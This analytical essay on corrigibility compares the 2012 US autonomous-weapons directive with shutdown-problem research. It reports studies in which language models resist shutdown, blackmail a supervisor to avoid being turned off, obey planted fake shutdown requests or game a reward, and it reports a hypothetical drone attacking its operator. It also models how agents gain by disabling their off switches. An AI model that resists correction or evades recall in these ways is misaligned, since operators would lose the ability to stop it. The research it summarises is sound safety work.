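These findings include no case of a machine resisting correction. After the F/A-18 shooting, the Air Force prohibited Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, and Hawley records no further launches in that campaign. There is no sign that anyone tried to stop the Patriot in time, so a more corrigible one would not have saved the aircrew.

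Getting people to intervene was the harder problem. Hawley argues that humans are very poor at watching an automated system for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. In his view, an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice a fully automated weapon. Training was still a problem two decades later, when the cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in December 2024. Investigators blamed a series of missteps, rushed training and failed equipment, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

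CNAS considered a weapon that stops responding to commands and compared it to a "mad guard dog". But it was describing a malfunction, in which a broken weapon makes an area dangerous much as a minefield would, whereas an incorrigible machine could be working perfectly.

### What the directive left out

The directive excludes some machines at both ends of the scale of agency. Mines, which are among the exclusions, can wait for years and then explode without further human input, but they do nothing else that resembles agency. The Department of Defense doesn't explain in the directive why it excluded mines, but the most likely reason is that other rules already covered them.

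The directive excludes unarmed platforms because they can't attack anything. Yet an unarmed surveillance drone might plan its own route and adapt to obstacles, which would give it more agency than Phalanx. SIPRI notes that autonomous navigation may pose no significant ethical, legal or strategic risk, while autonomous targeting causes greater concern. That makes sense if the worry is who gets shot, but less sense if the worry is whether a machine will return when its operator recalls it.

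The exclusion of cyberspace systems matters most for corrigibility, because a program on a network has more ways to escape correction than a missile does, even if it is no more intelligent than the missile's software. The program may be able to copy itself, change its own permissions or interfere with the computer that an operator would use to stop it, while a missile can't get at the console that controls it.

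The Pentagon kept this exclusion of cyber systems when it revised the directive in 2023. Horowitz told reporters that other policies already governed the development and use of such systems, and that the department did not think it necessary to add a cyber requirement "at this time", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*. Software agents have since acted outside their authorisation on computer networks, which the directive does not cover. OpenAI found that its own agents had likely carried out a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

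### Whom or what the duties bind

The directive's list of responsibilities has ten entries, each for an official or a group of officials, and none for the weapons themselves. For example, the under secretary for personnel oversees training, the general counsel provides guidance on legal reviews, and the Pentagon's head of public affairs approves guidance on public statements about these weapons.

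On one reading, the directive regulates people's decisions, such as which weapons to fund and when to use them. It would then belong with early rules on products and decisions, despite its title.

This mismatch is subtler than the usual contrast between rules on agents and rules on products, data or decisions. A rule can concern machines that act and still put every duty on the people around them. Such a rule may not cover the machine's own dispositions, meaning how the machine tends to behave in particular circumstances.

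On the other reading, the directive regulates the weapon itself. Some of its clauses, such as the time limit on engagements and the rule on lost communications, describe how a weapon must behave, and designers have to build in those dispositions. A car safety standard similarly regulates the car, even though it binds the manufacturer.

The reading based on behaviour is more convincing. Privacy and product-safety laws also place duties on people and companies, so if a rule governed only those who hold duties under it, no rule could govern a machine. The regulated-object explanation would then fit every rule and could not distinguish one from another.

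A corrigibility clause would also have fit the directive's format. In a sentence much like the one on lost communications, the department could have required designers to ensure that a weapon does not act to prevent or delay its own deactivation. The directive regulates several dispositions, but not how a weapon responds to people trying to stop it. This omission was reasonable for Phalanx or Harpy, because neither weapon could resist being stopped.

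This gives the regulated-object explanation some support, though less than it first appears. The directive covers any weapon that meets its definitions, not only those that existed in 2012, and that would include one that plans, learns or represents its own shutdown. It also makes the under secretary for policy responsible for reviewing the guidance as technology advances. A defender of the explanation can fairly claim that the drafters had no example of a resistant machine in service, but their rule already applied to one if anyone built it.

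CSIS proposes redefining an autonomous weapon as "any agent" that can select and engage targets once activated, including the software that directs other weapons. This definition would cover more of the systems that might plan, but the test would still be whether a person picks the target. The definition alone would not require the agent to accept correction.

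## What corrigibility demands of a machine

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the term in *Corrigibility* (2015). They had in mind machines that could consider disabling an off switch or persuading their operators not to press it. The weapons of 2012 could not consider either action.

The paper deals with agents that maximise expected utility. A utility function scores every possible outcome, and the agent takes the action with the highest average score, weighted by probability. Such an agent "prefers" an action only in the sense that the action scores higher. Under almost any utility function, continuing to run scores higher than shutting down, which gives the agent an incentive to avoid shutdown that designers have to remove.

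### The requirements

Soares and colleagues informally define a corrigible agent as one that tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps them. It doesn't manipulate anyone, and it tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

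For the narrower case of an agent with a shutdown button, they set five requirements for the utility function:

- It must give the agent a reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
- It must not give the agent a reason to prevent a press.
- It must not give the agent a reason to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
- It must give the agent a reason to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
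- Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal task.

This list doesn't name manipulation, but lying to the operators is one way to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button. An agent with an incentive to be shut off can be dangerous, because if it can't reach the button itself, it might do something destructive so that its operators press it. The rule about building other agents covers the case where a program shuts down when told to, but a helper it wrote carries on with the job. The last requirement rules out machines that are safe only because they do nothing.

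The paper rejects giving the agent a large penalty for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button, because the penalty would give the agent a reason to look for forms of deception that its programmers forgot to define. It compares this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. The paper calls instead for an agent with no incentive to resist, which is a stricter standard than an agent that would resist but can't. Ordinary safety engineering often settles for a barrier, such as the guard on a saw, which works well because a saw doesn't search for a way around it.

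### Utility indifference

Suppose a machine scores 10 for finishing its task and 1 for shutting down properly. There is a 50% chance that its operators will order a shutdown. The machine can disable its shutdown button, but doing so lowers its score by 1.

Allow the button: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5

Disable the button: 10 − 1 = 9

The machine disables the shutdown button because it expects a higher score from carrying on. If the designers raised the score for shutdown to 20, the machine would do best by pressing the button itself. To avoid both outcomes, the score for shutdown has to match what the machine could expect from carrying on.

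Utility indifference, a technique from the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong, calculates the correction that makes the two match:

correction = expected task score if nobody presses − expected shutdown score if somebody does

Here the correction is 10 − 1 = 9, which the machine receives only when it shuts down on command. Allowing the button is now worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (1 + 9) = 10, while disabling it is still worth 9, so the machine does not disable it. The machine also gains nothing by pressing the button itself, because the expected value is 10 either way.

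The correction has to change as the value the machine expects from continuing its task changes. If the task became worth 50 halfway through, a fixed correction of 9 would leave shutdown worth only 10, and the machine would again have a reason to disable the button. The designers also have to decide when to measure that expected value. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a naive version that gives the machine whatever value it expected when it reached the point where someone could press the button. The machine may still have a reason to avoid reaching that point.

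Even the better version is seriously flawed, because the machine won't give up any utility to keep the button working. Suppose the button's wire is fraying and repairing it would reduce the machine's utility by 0.1. The machine's expected utility is 9.9 if it repairs the wire and 10 if it doesn't, so it lets the wire break.

The same flaw affects the systems that the machine builds. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that including a stop function for the machinery would reduce the agent's utility by 0.1, and that without one, the machinery would keep running after a shutdown order, an outcome worth −1,000 under the shutdown part of the utility function. The correction then grows from 9 to 1,010, which keeps the total at 10. The agent leaves out the stop function to avoid losing 0.1. Soares and colleagues prove that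 this happens however small that loss is and however bad the consequences for shutdown are.

A second flaw is that the agent acts as if committing to shut down after bad news could stop the bad news from happening. Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press would be 10, and the correction would give the agent 10 after a press as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin.

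Soares and colleagues thought that replacing conditional reasoning (what is likely, given that nobody pressed the button) with counterfactual reasoning (what would happen if nobody pressed it) might fix the coin problem. They were less hopeful about the agent's neglect of its own button, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. They concluded that the shutdown problem remained "wide-open".

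They also doubted that the requirements fit together. An agent that should preserve its shutdown behaviour but otherwise maximise its task needs to know how much time and effort to spend on preservation. If it spends none, the button will eventually stop working, but if it spends without limit, it might use vast resources checking the button repeatedly. Even "shut down" is hard to define for an agent halfway through constructing a building. Stopping every crane at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling the work safely could keep parts of the agent running for days.

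Later researchers have made some progress. *Human Control* (2023) found that no existing algorithm met all the criteria in general, though one approach did in some toy problems. It also describes a variant, causal indifference, that gives an agent reasons to stay ready for shutdown and to avoid building incorrigible helpers. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) claims that its method can make any goal meet every requirement except the one about building other agents, for which it offers an extension.

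### The off-switch game

Utility indifference treats a shutdown order as something to compensate the machine for, whereas *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats it as information. The paper's robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences as fully as possible but isn't sure what they are. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

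Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10, while switching off is worth 0.

Act immediately: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Defer to a human who never errs: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does better by deferring, because the human will block the action only when it would do harm. The robot would also accept a loss of up to 4 to repair a broken off switch, whereas the indifferent machine wouldn't accept a loss of even 0.1.

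This result depends on the human's judgment. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring is worth:

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

That beats acting only while *e* is below 0.4. The threshold is the same as the robot's own chance of being wrong, and in this simplified version of the game it always is, provided the robot's best guess is to act. A robot that is 95% sure of itself defers only to a human who errs less than 5% of the time. (The paper uses a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.)

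This is sometimes the right behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But it also means that the off switch's safety depends on the robot's opinion of the person using it. The robot that operators would most need to stop, an overconfident one with a low opinion of them, would have a reason to disable the switch.

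Designers can't avoid this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot with no idea what people want can't pick a useful action to propose, and according to the paper, the loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

The game is also very simple. The robot makes one choice and can learn what the human wants only from what the human does with the switch. "The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, use that source to learn what the human wants, and then decide for itself whether to stop.

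*Corrigibility Transformation* raises a more basic objection: the robot must already be trying to serve the human's interests, and nobody knows how to guarantee that. Soares and colleagues had made a similar point a year earlier. They imagined an agent that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is uncertain what produces it. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Its uncertainty about how to reach the goal doesn't help, because the goal itself is wrong.

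### Learning from interruptions

Some machines, like the simulated drone that picks up a habit of flying behind hills, learn by trial and error rather than by calculating the value of an off switch. *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) states that such an agent must not learn from one interruption to avoid the next.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot counts these interruptions as part of the job, a trip outside is worth 0.5 on average, so it learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to go out.

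Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. In reinforcement learning, an agent estimates how much reward each action will lead to and updates the estimate with experience. Leaving out some details, two common methods update it like this:

Q-learning: reward now + estimated value of the *best* next action

Sarsa: reward now + estimated value of the next action the agent *actually takes*

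Going outside earns no reward itself, but it lets the robot carry a box, which is worth 1. Q-learning therefore values going outside at 0 + 1 = 1, even on rainy days, because carrying a box is still the best next action. Sarsa averages the dry trips, worth 1, with the rainy ones, worth 0, and gets 0.5. Staying in to sort boxes earns 0.6, so the robot keeps going out if it uses Q-learning and stays in if it uses Sarsa.

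For this to work, the interruption has to temporarily override the robot's behaviour, as if the robot had chosen to stop, rather than appear as an event in its surroundings. Orseau and Armstrong also show that a small change makes Sarsa safe to interrupt. After an interruption, the modified algorithm updates its estimate using the action it would have chosen instead of the one the operator forced on it.

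The mathematical guarantee holds only if the robot keeps trying every action in every situation, which it can't do if interruptions always stop it in the same place. The button must therefore sometimes fail early on, which is tolerable in a simulator but much less so in a warehouse, and its chance of working must rise towards 100% as the robot learns.

Safe interruptibility and the off-switch game also treat the operator's action in opposite ways. Under safe interruptibility, the warehouse robot should behave as if nobody will interrupt it again, so it learns nothing about rain from being carried inside. This makes sense if the designers chose the right rewards, as Orseau and Armstrong assume. If the rewards are wrong, the robot ignores a warning about them when it disregards the interruption.

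"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves open whether every learning method can be made safe to interrupt. It names policy search, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly, as an unclear case. This matters for language models because developers mostly use methods from that family to train them with reinforcement learning. Scheduled interruptions may also need a different solution, since a robot that shuts down at 2 am every night should prepare by putting down whatever it is carrying.

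### Whether the incentive would lead to resistance

All this work assumes that a capable agent would have an incentive to resist shutdown unless designers remove that incentive. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) accepts that agents can resist shutdown but doubts that the arguments show they would do so when the stakes are catastrophic. An agent may have several goals, and if one of them is to respect people's wishes, resisting shutdown could frustrate that goal while serving another.

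Thorstad's main target is a theorem by another philosopher, Elliott Thornley. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will reliably cause the button to be pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen then. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, apart from the consequences.

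Thorstad replies with a story about his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog wants to eat the thing, but it also wants to obey. An artificial agent could likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request might also change the agent's beliefs, since people who urgently want to stop a machine often know that something is going wrong.

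This is a fair criticism of the theorem as a proof that disaster is likely. It's less reassuring as engineering advice, because it assumes that the agent cares about people's wishes, and designers would need a way to check that. Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. Thorstad's standard also requires the agent to cause a catastrophe after people have emphatically told it to stop, but an agent can be dangerously hard to stop long before that.

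Thorstad also argues that some remedies have drawbacks that are too large. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, trained agents in simple grid games to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. The agents learned this and still collected nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had. But such an agent has no reason to choose a longer run even when it could collect a thousand more coins that way. Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on how often real systems resist shutdown.

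### Whether language models stop when told

In a 2025 experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, Anthropic's language model Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The researchers tested 16 models in similar scenarios.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such studies, rates the evidence for self-preservation as consistent but weak. In the scenarios, a model could preserve its goal only by acting harmfully, so the models may just have been solving the problem they were given. Some models also cited the good of the organisation, not their own survival, to justify their actions.

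Thorstad describes a plainer test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour. The researchers asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that its next request for a problem would trigger a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

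In this first version, the researchers told the models to finish the problems but did not tell them to accept shutdown. When the user prompt included an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if it interrupted the task lowered the rate to 67%. The rate fell to 2% only when the researchers gave the instruction priority over "literally any other instruction".

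*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in more ordinary settings. The researchers inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of AI agents at work and observed what each model did next. The recordings came from two standard sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding assistants. Seven models, 150 recordings, six wordings of the request and ten points of interruption made 63,000 tests.

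The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a shutdown request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The researchers ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check, and another in which they hid a fake shutdown request in a file or query result that the model read while working.

| Model | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
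|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored 23% of the requests to stop that it couldn't verify and none that it could, and it obeyed only one fake request. Its apparent resistance was probably caution about who was asking. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked obedient when it had no way to verify requests, but it also stopped for most of the fake ones, so anyone who could plant a line of text in its files could have halted its work.

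Doubt about the sender doesn't explain every failure, since 61% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. The published percentages work out to roughly 300 such cases across all three settings, or about 0.5% of the 63,000 tests.

### A drive or confused instructions

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* examined the Palisade setup and concluded that the models had misunderstood what their users wanted. It traced Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown to a mistaken attempt to complete what the model took to be its main goal. The resistance disappeared when the researchers made clear that accepting shutdown came first. According to Thorstad, it also disappeared in three leading models when the researchers told them they were being shut down to be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. A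 model with a drive to survive should have resisted more after being told this.

This is good evidence against a survival drive, but the theory of corrigibility doesn't depend on one. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, in a line Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The Palisade researchers didn't claim to have found a survival drive either, so the two teams disagree less than it might seem.

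The theory explains less well why the behaviour changed so easily. An agent with a fixed utility function shouldn't lose its incentive to resist being stopped because someone adds a sentence to its instructions. But instructions set much of a language model's goal, so a clearer prompt can remove the conflict between finishing the task and stopping. Resistance is therefore easier to fix than the theory suggests, as long as whoever writes the prompt thinks to address it.

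The ShutdownMod results partly support both sides. On SWE-chat, the highest rate of non-compliance came from the plainest request, which told the model to stop and not continue with the task. Qwen failed to comply with it 18% of the time, which unclear wording does not easily explain. In about a quarter of all non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the model put the task first. In a SWE-bench test, Kimi was warned that its budget was nearly used up and ordered to stop, but it treated the warning as a reason to work faster.

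In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses, the model agreed to stop but then chose the option to postpone the shutdown, which looks like a simple mistake. Biyani and colleagues caution that the reasons a model gives may not be its real motives, and on SWE-bench about half of the non-compliant responses included no reason.

These tests mostly cover the first of the five requirements, shutting down on command. A model that passes them might still influence whether the command is given, or build a helper that ignores it. The review of loss-of-control studies found a similar gap in research on self-preservation, which had covered reactions to an immediate threat but not slower strategies, such as hiding abilities or acquiring resources in advance.

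## Which corrigibility requirements the directive covers

Most corrigibility requirements have a rough counterpart in the 2012 directive. The table lists the clause closest to each requirement. The requirement to defer when unsure comes from the off-switch game, and the rest come from Soares and colleagues.

| Requirement | Nearest clause in the directive | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|
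| Shut down on command | Clear procedures for operators to deactivate system functions | Whether the weapon would act to avoid the command |
| Defer to people when unsure | End an engagement that overruns its time, or seek operator input | Doubt about the target or the goal |
| Don't interfere with the switch | Safeties and anti-tamper mechanisms | Interference by the weapon itself |
| Don't manipulate operators | Traceable feedback on system status | Feedback that is accurate but misleading |
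| Repair or report broken safety measures | In supervised weapons, an override that works despite a failure | Whether the weapon has any reason to maintain the override |
| Don't cause your own shutdown | None (the time limit can even require a weapon to stop itself) | Any incentive to get switched off |
| Stay corrigible through changes | Regression tests after every change | Changes in how the weapon responds to being stopped |
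| Build only helpers that obey shutdown | The rules for semi-autonomous weapons also cover submunitions | Software or machines that the weapon creates |
| Otherwise do the task well | Realistic tests that the weapon functions as anticipated | Very little |

### Stopping and asking

The off switch is the most obvious overlap between the directive and the corrigibility requirements. Soares and colleagues call it straightforward to program a simple agent to shut down at the press of a button. Problems begin only when an agent is capable enough to consider ways around the button.

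In Nayebi's (2026) restatement of the requirement, the agent "willingly shuts down". The directive's deactivation clause has no equivalent of "willingly", because it describes only what people can do with the controls.

The time limit is a closer match. Like the robot in the off-switch game, a weapon that can't finish in time must stop or hand the decision back to a person. But elapsed time triggers this handover, rather than uncertainty about the target. Suppose a weapon has 30 minutes to find an enemy radar, and after five minutes it detects a signal with a 60% chance of being that radar and a 40% chance of being a civilian airport's. The robot in the game would check with its operator. The time limit doesn't require the weapon to check, because it has 25 minutes left. When the 30 minutes are up, it must stop or ask, even if it has just identified the right radar with certainty.

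A time limit is a crude substitute for uncertainty, but it still applies when a weapon is overconfident. The robot in the off-switch game, by contrast, stops deferring to humans if it becomes too confident.

A weapon that stops itself when its time limit is up would be acceptable despite the requirement that an agent shouldn't cause its own shutdown. That requirement is aimed at agents that score higher when they are off, and a timer creates no such incentive unless the designers reward the weapon for stopping. The weapon would also be acceptable under Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem, which drops the requirement because he doesn't assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when continuing would lead to catastrophe.

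### Tampering, feedback and software changes

Anti-tamper mechanisms protect a weapon from outsiders, but corrigibility requires keeping the weapon from disabling its own off switch. A sealed case around the radio receiver works well against outsiders. But if the weapon's software manages battery power and learns that the weapon can fly longer with the receiver off, it could turn the receiver off without breaking the seal or setting off an alarm, because it has permission to send that command.

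The theory of corrigibility also has a gap, because it mostly assumes that whoever presses the shutdown button is authorized to do so. The directive's rules on information assurance don't make that assumption. An enemy could easily switch off a drone that obeyed every order to stop, and language models have already stopped work in response to forged shutdown requests.

Traceable feedback helps operators notice problems, but it can't rule out manipulation. A weapon could display ten facts in favour of an attack and put the one fact against it at the bottom of the screen. Feedback is harder to manipulate if it comes from a source separate from the targeting software, such as a fuel gauge wired directly to the tank. A status message such as "searching, no targets found" may come from the same software that chose the target. The directive doesn't require a separate source.

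Theorists haven't solved the problem of getting agents to inform people properly either. According to *Human Control*, causal indifference, the improved version of utility indifference, still gives an agent no incentive to do so. A simple engineering rule that status reports must bypass the planning software might help more.

The directive's rule on regression testing is more promising because it doesn't list the critical safety features that testers must recheck. A test team could count "does not avoid recall" as one of them, though the directive doesn't suggest this, and would then have to check for it after every update.

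### Two wordings of "loss of control"

The directive mentions loss of control eleven times. Three mentions include the words "to unauthorized parties", two in the main policy section and one in the duties of the director of operational test and evaluation. The other eight refer only to "loss of control of the system". Four of those are in Enclosure 3, which contains the checklists for senior review, three are in the list of responsibilities, and one is in Enclosure 2, on testing.

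The difference matters because a weapon that evaded its operators would be out of control even if nobody else had taken control of it. The shorter wording might cover that case, but the longer wording doesn't.

The shorter version is probably shorthand, since Enclosure 2 uses it while citing the paragraph that contains the full phrase. The directive also uses the short version for the under secretary for acquisition and the long version for the testing director, though both oversee testing. It is very unlikely that the Department of Defense wanted the under secretary to look for runaway weapons and the testing director to look only for hijacked ones.

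But the officials who review a weapon have to apply the directive as written. Enclosure 3 requires them to ensure that the design addresses failures that could lead to loss of control, and it doesn't mention anyone else gaining control. In ordinary English, losing control of a drone includes being unable to recall it.

The glossary strengthens this broader reading. It defines a failure as an actual or perceived loss of intended function, or an inability to perform "as intended or designed". Its list of possible causes is explicitly incomplete and includes several that can occur without an enemy, such as coding errors and unanticipated situations.

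A weapon that avoids recall fits this definition because its operators intended recall to work and it doesn't, which is a loss of intended function. The fit is a little awkward, since the weapon can still return and may be doing exactly what its training rewarded, so in one sense it performs as designed.

Scharre, who led the drafting group, later used the broader meaning himself. In his 2016 paper for CNAS, he defines a failure as any situation in which an autonomous system no longer behaves as its operator intends, and effective control as the ability to predict and correct the system's behaviour. Neither definition requires an outsider to be involved. The paper can't settle what the 2012 text meant, but it suggests that the broad meaning came naturally to someone who knew that text well.

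On this reading, officials would have a duty to minimise the risk of a runaway weapon, but the directive would give them little help in finding one. A test team that worked through the listed causes would examine the code, the radio link and the enemy's decoys, but not the weapon's own objective, which isn't listed.

### The same switch on two weapons

Suppose engineers fit two drones with the same deactivation switch, which makes them enter a safe state and fly home when an operator sends a coded radio signal. The first drone is an interceptor that patrols above a base and follows fixed rules like those of the Phalanx gun. The second is a hypothetical planner that works out its own route and was trained with a reward of 1 for each target it destroys.

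The planner's mission lasts 60 minutes and it can destroy a target every six minutes, or ten in all. Operators sometimes recall it halfway through, when it has destroyed five. It can also fly behind a ridge where the radio signal doesn't reach, but the detour costs six minutes and therefore one target. If the probability of a recall is *p*, the expected rewards are:

Stay in contact: 10 × (1 − *p*) + 5 × *p* = 10 − 5*p*

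Fly behind the ridge: 9

The planner does better behind the ridge whenever *p* is more than 0.2. The interceptor might also lose contact behind a ridge, but only by accident, because the chance of a recall has no effect on where it flies.

The simplest tests don't distinguish the two drones. On the ground, both enter the safe state every time an operator sends the signal. Both state transition matrices include a route from every state back to the safe one. After a software update, a regression test confirms that the switch still works on both drones, although retraining may have changed where the planner tends to fly.

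Realistic trials might expose the planner, but only if testers recall the drone often enough. Suppose they recall it in one trial out of ten. Staying in contact is then worth 9.5, so the planner keeps the drone away from the ridge and passes. In the field, commanders change their minds more often and recall the drone on half its missions. Staying in contact is now worth only 7.5, so the planner sends the drone behind the ridge, out of contact. Its behavior changes because the probability of recall is different, not because it is deceiving anyone.

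(This assumes that the planner can predict how likely a recall is. A simpler learner that had picked up a fixed habit of flying behind ridges would probably do so during trials as well, which would make it easier to catch.)

A better trial would change only the chance of recall and measure whether the drone spends more time out of contact. The directive's requirement to analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour is broad enough to cover this. But its guidance on realistic testing concentrates on complex surroundings and adaptive enemies rather than on a weapon that adapts, as in this case.

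The directive's time limit would still reduce the damage if the designers built it as a hard stop, because the planner would go into its safe state after 60 minutes, wherever it was. It could destroy about five targets between the recall order and the stop.

CNAS uses the hazard of a weapon's task and the time before a person can correct a failure to estimate how much damage the weapon could do. That time depends on the radio and the operator for both the interceptor and the planner, but in the planner's case it also depends on the planner itself.

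### Tests that look for the disposition

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a test for this kind of behaviour, in which a simulated robot moves through a warehouse made of square cells. The robot earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. A cell on its route has a 50% chance of freezing it until the run ends at 100 steps, but the robot can take a detour to a button that disables this interruption.

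The direct route takes 8 steps and the detour 12, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026). The expected scores are therefore:

Direct route: 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29

Disable the interruption: 50 − 12 = 38

A robot that maximises its score will press the button. A second score, hidden from the robot, counts only the runs without an interruption. The direct route earns 42 on that score and the detour earns 38, so a robot that makes no effort to avoid interruption scores higher.

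Even this test can give a false pass. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the warehouse into text and ran four language models through it without explaining the goal or the rewards. One of them, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, averaged 41.27 on the hidden score, close to the maximum. But its reasoning showed that it accepted interruption only because it had mistaken the interruption cell for an object to collect. After entering the cell and freezing, it concluded that the object "must have been picked up".

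A machine can also behave well during a test and badly in use. Leike and colleagues cite diesel cars that changed their behaviour when they detected an emissions test. Those cars had no goals of their own, so a test can miss bad behaviour even in a machine with very little agency.

### The drone that turned on its operator

In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference that seemed to describe the planner's problem in a real weapon. According to PolitiFact, he described a simulated test in which an AI-enabled drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a person gave the final go-ahead. The drone had learned in training that destroying the sites was the preferred outcome, so it responded to a "no-go" by attacking the operator. After further training taught it not to kill the operator,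 it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

The test never took place. The Air Force denied it on the evening of Thursday 1 June, and the society published a correction the next day. In the correction, which Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes, the society said that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. Hamilton said, "We've never run that experiment", and added that the Air Force wouldn't need to run it to realise that the outcome was plausible, according to Gizmodo Australia.

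The story is therefore not evidence that any weapon has resisted its operators. It does illustrate the argument Soares and colleagues made against penalties, because the drone in the story found another way to silence the operator after training had ruled out the first.

Whether such a drone could learn this depends partly on the simulator. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that a learning agent can discover by trial and error that locking a door or disabling the operator makes a run last longer and earn more reward. But a drone can't discover the value of destroying a tower in a simulator that doesn't contain one. Leaving the operator and the tower out of the simulation would keep the drone from learning to attack them, but would also hide any tendency to do so from testers.

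Hamilton's drone would have been semi-autonomous under the directive, because a person approved each target. The operator and the tower weren't approved targets, so both attacks would have counted as unintended engagements. The rule on lost communications would also have applied, and it is directly relevant to the drone's incentive to destroy the tower.

Suppose there are ten missile sites and the operator would approve strikes on six. If the drone waits for approval, it destroys six. If it destroys the communications tower and treats silence as permission, it destroys all ten. If the operator hasn't yet approved any sites, the rule on lost communications prohibits the drone from attacking them after it loses contact. A drone that obeyed this rule would destroy no sites after destroying the tower, six fewer than if it had waited.

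The Department of Defense probably wrote this rule with jamming in mind. But by treating lost contact as a refusal, the rule also removes a reason for the drone to cut its own communications. Corrigibility researchers try to remove the same kind of incentive with utility functions.

The rule works only if the operator approves targets after launch. If the operator selected all ten sites beforehand and planned to cancel four by radio, the rule would let the drone attack all ten once the link was gone. Destroying the tower before the cancellations arrived would let it attack four more sites. Designers would also have to build the rule as a fixed lock on the weapons. If they only deducted points for breaking it, the drone would break it whenever it expected to gain more points than it lost.

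### Corrigibility under other names

A defender of the directive could argue that it always included corrigibility, but in engineering terms. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes the directive's approach as "control-by-design" because it focuses on the weapon's design stage. Designers also have to build in corrigibility beforehand. The time limit and the rule on lost communications both affect how a weapon behaves when nobody can correct it.

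This argument is convincing for the weapons of 2012, because a corrigible Phalanx would have added nothing for an operator who already had a working switch and enough time to use it.

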